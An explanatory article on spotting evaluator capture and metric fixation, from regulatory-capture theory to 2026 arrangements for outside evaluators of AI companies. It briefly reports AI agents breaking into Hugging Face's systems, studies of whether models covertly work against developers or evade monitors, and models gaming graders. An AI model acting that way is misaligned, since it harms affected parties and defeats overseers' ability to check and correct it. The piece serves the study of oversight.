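# Early-warning signals of evaluator capture and metric fixation

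## Evaluator capture, metric fixation and warning signals defined

Evaluator capture and metric fixation are two ways an evaluator's judgement can go wrong. An evaluator is a person, organisation or automated system that judges another party's product, conduct or performance. Financial auditors, hospital inspectors, credit-rating agencies and exhaust-testing laboratories are evaluators, and so is a language model that grades another language model's answers. The company, institution or AI system being judged is the evaluated party. Capture is a lasting shift in the evaluator's judgements towards the evaluated party's interests, caused by that party's influence. Metric fixation is treating a numerical indicator as a replacement for judgement about the purpose behind it. People rely on evaluators mostly where they cannot check for themselves, so either failure can last for years before an accident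 or scandal exposes it. Early-warning signals are of interest because they would reveal the failure sooner.

AI has made the question pressing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies building the most capable AI systems also hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. Those companies therefore largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to read the results. Kalkar and colleagues think capture could grow out of the recent turn to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. The concepts are older than AI, and most of the thinking about capture concerns government regulators, who are evaluators with the power to punish.

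### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He described the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to use to get cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products or enforced prices. An industry will often prefer barriers against new rivals over a cash subsidy, because newcomers would enter and share the subsidy. Stigler supported his thesis by comparing rules with the interests of those they affected, as in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways ran long hauls and so faced little competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for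 four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though readers have long identified him with it. A fifty-year retrospective in the online publication ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the famous thesis as the prime example.

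Almost any rule benefits somebody, and an industry can benefit through coincidence, error or bureaucratic drift, so a benefit alone does not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which capture exists when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture then has to supply a falsifiable model of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry sought the move and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

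A letter from 1892 illustrates the difference. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that supervised the railways would grow more and more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records a prediction by an interested observer and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

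This strict standard misses some cases, which they accept because they think over-diagnosis is far more common. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, does not quite meet the standard, although by Stigler's count it had not let in one new trunk airline since 1938. They think the Board is probably the closest to a demonstrated American case, but they still call the proof of the industry's part "elusive".

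Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive, so a weakly captured evaluator may still be worth having. Stigler had in mind industries that acquire rules to keep rivals out, but Carpenter and Moss add a "corrosive" form, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. This form fits auditors and testing institutes better, because their typical failure is leniency.

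Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared, unspoken understandings of the world, so that regulators come to hold the industry's outlook without a bribe or even the hope of a job. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as higher in status, and people in their social networks. He cites laboratory experiments in which participants sorted into groups on trivial grounds gave more money to members of their own group, and participants labeled "star" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game. These experiments make cultural capture plausible but do not measure it in a working agency.

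Kwak gives an anecdote from 2010, when members of the team setting up a new consumer-protection bureau visited a large financial institution. A company executive introduced himself to someone he thought was on the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's existing regulator. Such agencies typically keep a group of their own employees on site at large institutions.

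Kwak himself says that this need not be capture in the strict sense. In one of his cases, a Californian customer sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which left the bank subject only to South Dakota's favourable law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. An honest official could have believed that sparing banks the fee rules of fifty states would make credit cheaper, even though the rule looks like a favour to the bank. A bad outcome would not settle the question either, since a reasonable policy can have bad luck. Two years later, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded outright that proof is difficult, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them and data on regulators' social lives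 are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for that difficulty and require proof of intent here, as they do in all other cases.

Evaluator capture is a lasting shift caused by the evaluated party's influence. This definition requires more than Stigler's but less than Carpenter and Moss's, since it does not require proof of intent, which would come too late for a warning. It covers an inspector who has adopted a company's outlook after years in its offices, even if nobody planned it, but not a verdict that happens to suit the company. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that society has never agreed on the measurements, red flags and warning signs that would identify capture.

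### Metric fixation

Relying on numbers can mislead an evaluator even without outside influence. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart made the remark that became Goodhart's law at a conference the Reserve Bank of Australia called in 1975. He was discussing monetary targeting, the attempt to manage an economy by controlling the growth of its money supply, and suggested that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A policy that turns the number into a target changes those institutions.

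Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), holds that the more decisions depend on any quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana taught disadvantaged children for a fee that rose with the pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal had been better scores on that one test. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People distrusted the vote counts, which elaborate precautions protected, and trusted the census, which had few. He attributed this to the fact that votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.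 He fairly described his evidence as serious but mostly anecdotal.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes Goodhart's law from Campbell's law. Goodhart noticed that inferences break down when the rules change, and Campbell noticed that people exploit the rules. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies several distinct failures under that name, some of which involve no misconduct. For example, height correlates with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest, so height is a weaker guide to skill at the top of the range. A score that drifts away from its goal is therefore not proof that somebody gamed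 it.

The historian Jerry Z. Muller coined the term "metric fixation", which he describes in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He means the belief that numerical indicators of comparative performance can and should replace professional judgement, and that the best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to their numbers. While Goodhart and Campbell describe what happens to a measure under pressure, Muller describes the beliefs behind that pressure and lists the results. Some surgeons refuse difficult patients when their success rates become public, and some police officers leave crimes unrecorded when their promotion depends on crime figures. He also notes that the intelligence analysts who eventually located Osama bin Laden would have had a measured productivity of zero for years. An evaluator looking for a rare and serious danger is in much the same position.

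Manheim credits measurement with improvements in medicine, public safety and education. But problems start when people forget that they are using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal they cannot measure directly or in time.

### Who games what

Gaming means raising a measured score without a matching gain in what the score stands for. In every evaluation, the evaluator awards a score, and in most, a manager, client or funder also judges the evaluator by some number. People often conflate the two.

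An evaluated party can game the evaluator's test even when the evaluator is entirely sound. The Texarkana contractors did this, and an outside evaluator uncovered the problem.

An evaluator can also game the measure of its own work. That measure might be the number of reports completed, the number of contracts renewed or, for an automated judge (a model that scores outputs), the rate of agreement with a set of reference labels. Campbell mentions an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews. An inspectorate that counts finished reports risks getting rushed inspections in the same way. This is not capture, because the evaluated party has influenced nobody. It may even suffer, since a hurried inspector can fail a good hospital as easily as pass a bad one.

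These problems are hardest to recognise when they combine, so that the evaluated party games the test and the evaluator lets it pass because a strict finding would hurt the evaluator's own numbers. Kwak's account of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of American savings banks, fits this description. The agency collected fees from the banks it supervised and appeared to court them as "customers" by promising lax regulation. It also allowed one of them, IndyMac Bancorp, to backdate injections of capital, which made the bank look better capitalised than it was and helped it avoid further restrictions from the federal deposit insurer. Kwak does not show that the wish for fees caused this leniency, though the fees gave the agency a clear incentive to be lenient.

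The agency is also an example of how capture and metric fixation can reinforce each other. If a regulator measures its success by the number of institutions that pay it fees, each institution has influence over it because it can leave. Carpenter and Moss note that banks do choose their legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. A regulator that wants to keep its count up then has a reason to relax its supervision, which attracts the banks that most want lax supervision, and those banks make up more of the next year's count. Meanwhile, a formal capital ratio gives everyone a respectable figure to cite, even when the capital has been backdated. Kwak documents the courting of banks and the backdating, but the rest of this cycle is inference.

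### What makes a signal early

A signal is an observable quantity or event that is more likely when an evaluator is captured or gaming than when it is sound. For example, if every inspector has lunch with the plant's managers, the lunches don't help identify which inspectors are captured.

An early-warning signal must appear before the harm and be distinct from the failure itself. For example, a steady rise in the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client can be a signal because it can exist for years without a single compromised judgement, whereas news that the auditor approved false accounts reveals the failure itself. Carpenter and Moss compare claims of capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel bitterly with his son a few days earlier. The police have good reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him. A signal likewise justifies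 a closer look but doesn't prove capture. One direct way to look closer is a back-check, an independent re-measurement of a sample of the evaluator's findings.

A signal's sensitivity is the share of captured or gaming evaluators that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound evaluators that it flags. The base rate is the share of all evaluators that are captured or gaming. The lead time is the time between the first alarm and the harm or exposure it warns of.

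Improving one of these quantities tends to worsen another. A more sensitive signal catches more captured evaluators but also flags more sound ones. When the base rate of capture is low, even a fairly good signal can flag more sound evaluators than captured ones. The base rate depends on how capture is defined. Stigler treats capture as the normal condition. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread, but very few cases meet their full standard of proof. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore test the same signal on the same agencies and report quite different results. Earlier signals also tend to be less certain, since a new financial tie may appear long before any distorted finding, and in many cases none will follow.

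People disagree mainly about where to look for warning signals. Some would look first at the evaluator's ties, including who pays it, who employs its staff and who grants it access, because influence needs a channel. Others would watch how the evaluator works, because its scope may narrow, its rules may change or dissent may disappear before any verdict is distorted. A third group puts more trust in the findings themselves, because suspicious patterns or a failed back-check bear directly on the judgements that matter. When the evaluator is an automated judge, it may be best to watch the optimisation against it, since a model in training can keep gaining score after its real quality has stopped improving. The most sceptical view is that no signal will stay informative once people know it is being watched, so the effort should go into changing the arrangements under which evaluators work.

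## Signals in who pays, employs and grants access to the evaluator

An evaluator's ties through pay, employment and access can give early warning of capture because they exist from the day it signs the contract, before it has reached any finding. Outsiders can also assess these ties without being able to judge the evaluator's work. Anyone can compare a fee with the evaluator's total income, but few people are able to repeat a test of whether an AI model deceives its developers, and most of those few have no access to the model. Ties are also easier to correct than distorted judgements, because the parties can rewrite a contract before anyone relies on the results.

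Audit regulators have long set rules on auditors' ties to clients that apply whether or not anyone has found fault with an audit. Under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an audit firm may not sell many kinds of consulting to its audit clients, and the lead partner on an audit must leave that account after five years. Under the European Union's 2014 audit regulation, an auditor that has earned more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must tell that company's audit committee.

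In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for similar rules for outside checks on the leading AI companies: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between the industry and its auditors. Such rules became a practical question in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

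Whether such ties actually predict distorted findings is a separate question, which needs evidence of its own.

### Money

The share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from the company it evaluates shows how much the evaluator would lose if that company left. An observer can calculate this share by dividing a year's fees from the company by the evaluator's total revenue for that year, and repeat the calculation every year because a rising share can matter more than a high one.

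A client can provide a tiny share of an evaluation firm's revenue but a large share of the income of the unit that writes the findings. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic picked as its first embedded evaluator, reports revenue of about $70 billion for its 2025 financial year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If all of that minimum went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the firm's revenue. The same sum could dominate the income of Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, because Faculty is only a small part of a firm with some 799,000 staff. An observer should therefore calculate both shares.

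Companies can also compensate evaluators in kind. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, takes no compensation for its risk assessments. But it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A complete record of this support would list the tokens at the price other customers pay.

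An evaluator's other business with the party it evaluates can matter more than the evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture evaluated Claude, a harsh report could hurt a product that some of Accenture's own sales depend on. This tie can be recorded by listing every contract, partnership and resale agreement between the two companies, with its value, and noting when one begins or grows.

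Equity is a more direct incentive, since an evaluator that owns shares in a company gains when investors think well of it. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists holding no equity in the evaluated company as part of independence. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so a register of shareholdings would need to cover individual evaluators as well as their employer.

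Even a full register of shares would not show a possible sale of the evaluator itself, so past offers to buy it should also be recorded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, and OpenAI later chose it as one of its outside assessors. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values remaining a separate company, but a company that once considered buying an evaluator may do so again.

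### People and the choice of evaluator

Staff who hope to work for the evaluated party have a reason to be lenient, and staff who came from it may still share its outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. An observer can count how many of the evaluator's staff came from that party or left for it within, say, two years, and divide by team size. It helps to count arrivals and departures separately, because arrivals bring an outlook with them, while departures show the remaining staff where a career can lead. The count misses staff who hope for a job with the evaluated party but never get one.

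AI companies worry that evaluators who move between them will carry trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure could protect secrets but make evaluators less independent. An evaluator confined to one company would depend more heavily on it and could not compare its practices with a competitor's. Employees might also speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague is observing. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture's agreement leaves it free to work with other developers, which avoids the problem of being confined to one company.

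The company being evaluated usually chooses its evaluator. If it can pick among several, those with a reputation for leniency will tend to get the work, even if none of them ever changes a finding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without a uniform set of rules, outside evaluators face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess. An observer could note who made the choice, which other candidates were available, and whether the company replaced an evaluator soon after an unwelcome report. A replacement is the most telling of these signs, but it comes too late to warn anyone about the evaluator who lost the work and is better evidence about the successor.

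### Access, time and publication

An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to keep the company happy. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, have given a rare first-hand account of this pressure. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the two nonprofits investigated at OpenAI's offices. They said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from redactions,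 they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their account shows how evaluators could become lenient when a developer can withdraw their access, although a captured evaluator would have had good reason not to admit to this pressure.

An evaluator can log each access request, the date of the company's reply and whether it agreed, and note who may end the access under the contract and with how much notice. The log would show slower replies or more refusals long before the company withdrew access altogether.

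The log would also record how much time the evaluator had. OpenAI describes its earlier external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, but a team can make little use of that freedom without enough time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports METR's 2025 complaint that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The Hugging Face investigation grew from a planned two days to six days over three visits, but the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The useful measure is therefore the number of working days between the arrival of the necessary data and the deadline.

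A company's rights over what an evaluator publishes range from a veto on the whole text to the removal of a few narrow kinds of information. A contract seen by Reuters could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. METR worked under a similar arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public text.

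It matters a great deal whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. In a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. Under the terms described in Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of a summary written under such terms cannot tell whether it is complete or heavily cut. Evaluators could fix this by publishing how many passages the company asked to remove, how many of those requests they disputed, and how many of the removed passages supported a conclusion.

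### Disclosure standards and their gaps

Several groups have proposed that evaluators routinely disclose this kind of information. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. These conditions help an evaluator refuse a bad contract, but they are less useful for early warning, because a contract can meet them when it is signed and the relationship can then deteriorate for years as fees grow and staff get used to the arrangement.

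*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form to accompany each evaluation report. The evaluator would use it to state its identity and conflicts of interest, the scope and method of the work, the access and resources it had, how it protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Most of the existing reports examined in the paper left out important facts of this kind, including conflicts of interest and the level of access. The card would give an observer most of the information needed for the indicators, but it depends on the evaluator's honesty and sets no threshold at which a tie disqualifies the evaluator.

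Brundage and colleagues go further on both counts. They would make financial disclosure compulsory and set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which OpenAI later chose as assessors. Evaluators know best which terms hamper them, but they also have a stake in which ties a standard treats as harmless.

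All of these proposals assume that the parties are free to disclose their ties. They were not free to do so with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024 to measure AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch acknowledged this publicly only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

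Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement or that Epoch bent a result. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, an unfavourable result for its funder, though the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The case weakens the claim that ties are visible early. The tie existed before the benchmark appeared, but outsiders learned of it only when the headline score came out, so it gave the public no advance warning. A clause that forbids an evaluator to name its funder is also a warning sign, but only if outsiders can learn that the clause exists.

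### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that includes independent evaluation but no terms for carrying it out.

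Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it conceded that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, though it thought that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

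On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* presents the condition on commercial business alongside Accenture's existing partnership with Anthropic. The passage that AFP quotes from the letter does not define "significant", but a joint business group with 30,000 people in training would be hard to exclude.

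Reports soon cast doubt on the promises of editorial freedom. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it routinely redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

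Anthropic and METR agreed on the most generous terms so far on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

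Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison also points to a risk of capture, which Anthropic probably did not intend, since Kwak's anecdote about cultural capture concerns an employee of such a regulator. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The two criticisms conflict because evaluators need time inside a company to understand it but may absorb its outlook in the process, and rotation is the usual compromise.

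METR's terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. It is reasonable to start a new partner under tight restrictions, but the prospect of promotion gives an evaluator a motive to please Anthropic. If a harsh review made promotion less likely, promotion would be a reward that depends on findings, which the letter's signatories wanted to rule out. Anthropic could reduce this concern by publishing the criteria for moving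 up before a review begins.

OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms that Mowshowitz sets out differ a good deal between assessors:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
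- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

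Apollo also accepted an unusual limit. It cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Evaluators often learn from conversations what the documents leave out. OpenAI's staff may already have been wary of such conversations, since two employees whom it dismissed in October believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that account in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, so outsiders can count the refusals it reports.

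Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

### Two arrangements scored

Accenture and METR both work with Anthropic, so comparing them holds the evaluated party constant. In the table, "high" means the tie gives Anthropic obvious leverage, "low" means the known terms remove most of that leverage, and "unknown" means there is too little public information to tell. The ratings are judgements based on what was public by the end of November 2026.

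| Indicator | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Medium: direct payment, small for Accenture but perhaps large for Faculty | Low: no fee, though METR receives access and tokens |
| Other business | High: joint business group since December 2025 | Low: none known |
| Equity | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff movement | Unknown | Unknown: critics point to personal ties, but no count is public |
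| Choice of evaluator | High: Anthropic chose | High: Anthropic chose |
| Access | Unknown: terms still open in September | Medium: close to an employee's, but voluntary on Anthropic's part |
| Time allowed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | High: more limited rights than METR's | Low: no veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |

Other business is the indicator that best separates the two evaluators. It also gave the earliest warning, because the joint business group was public nine months before Accenture became an evaluator. Who chose the evaluator does not separate them, because Anthropic picked both, as AI companies generally do. That indicator shows a weakness of the whole system and is little help in finding the evaluator most at risk.

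Nearly half of the entries are unknown, even though these are among the most closely reported evaluation agreements in the industry. No rule requires either side to publish the missing facts. Readers may therefore be unable to tell an evaluator with alarming ties from one with none, and a scheme that treated missing entries as evidence of no problem would favor the evaluators that disclose least. It would be safer to count a missing entry as a mild warning until the evaluator fills it in.

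### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping evaluators' evidence from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both arguments arose in November, when METR published a review of the pace of AI development at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

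Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

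In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates and, according to METR, covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. He adds that the redactions also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

McCandlish's roadmap argument is plausible for a report on what makes AI research faster, but it applies most strongly to the most important evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. An honest company and a self-serving one might therefore redact the same paragraph for different reasons, and readers could not tell which they were dealing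 with. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted version and showing the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. A regulator who read both versions could judge whether the cuts had changed the meaning.

The November report is not a test of METR's new terms, because McCandlish describes the review as separate from the embedded programme, and work on it had begun earlier in the year. METR published its central estimate despite the redactions, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. That is some evidence against capture, though a company about to sell shares has some reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress.

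### The challenge to METR's independence

METR scores well on most of the known indicators, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It can evidently raise money elsewhere, as its website lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

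METR's reply addresses a narrower charge than the one the critics make. It could be entirely true even if a METR donor had a stake in Anthropic or a METR researcher were friends with an Anthropic employee. The AI safety community is small, and METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit in that community. These ties are weaker than a fee, because a donor two steps away from the company has less to threaten an evaluator with. They fit Kwak's account of influence through social networks better than any account based on payment, and so are hard to measure. METR could answer more fully by publishing its larger donors' holdings in AI companies and how many of its staff have moved to or from those companies.

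METR labels its published model evaluations either as partnerships or as work with no company involvement. The second group includes reports on the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An observer could in principle compare the two groups for signs of leniency, although the companies in them differ in many other ways.

METR depends on Anthropic for access that donors could not replace if the company withdrew it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, and it could not have done them in the same depth without the company's cooperation.

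## Signals in how the evaluator works: scope, rules and dissent

An evaluator can start asking easier questions without any change to the funding, ownership or contracts that formally protect its independence. The shift would appear in its work, for example in how it sets thresholds, edits drafts and treats staff who object. The people doing that work would notice first, perhaps before any published finding was wrong.

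This view is common among accident investigators, sociologists of organisational failure and inspectors general, who investigate US government agencies from within. A standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued on a conference call with NASA against launching in the cold the next morning. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident was surprised that witnesses never mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony.

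The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the longer history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over several years, engineers and managers found damage to the boosters' seals after flights and judged it an acceptable risk each time, gradually accepting more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Someone looking only for misconduct or financial ties would have missed the drift, but a dated record of what counted as acceptable damage would have shown it.

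Cases like this are biased because investigators start from a disaster and look back for warnings, and they rarely study organisations where engineers objected and nothing went wrong. Their reports can show that a signal came early, but not its false-alarm rate.

### Seven changes to watch

The evaluator needs to keep a record from the start to track each change in the table, because few people can reconstruct an old draft or an abandoned question years later. The last column gives the failure that each change more often suggests.

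| Change in the evaluator's work | Record needed | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Scope narrows between rounds | Questions, systems and interviews requested and granted in each round | Capture |
| Thresholds or methods change after results are known | Dated versions of the method, and the date the results arrived | Either |
| Adverse drafts soften before publication | Every draft, with the evaluated party's comments | Capture |
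| Questions that do not feed the headline number disappear | List of questions in each round, marked by whether they count towards the score | Metric fixation |
| Scores replace written judgement | Share of verdicts that depart from the score, with reasons | Metric fixation |
| Internal objections fall silent | Log of objections and their outcomes, plus an anonymous staff survey | Either |
| Staff who raise concerns leave or face punishment | Departures and sanctions matched with earlier objections | Either |

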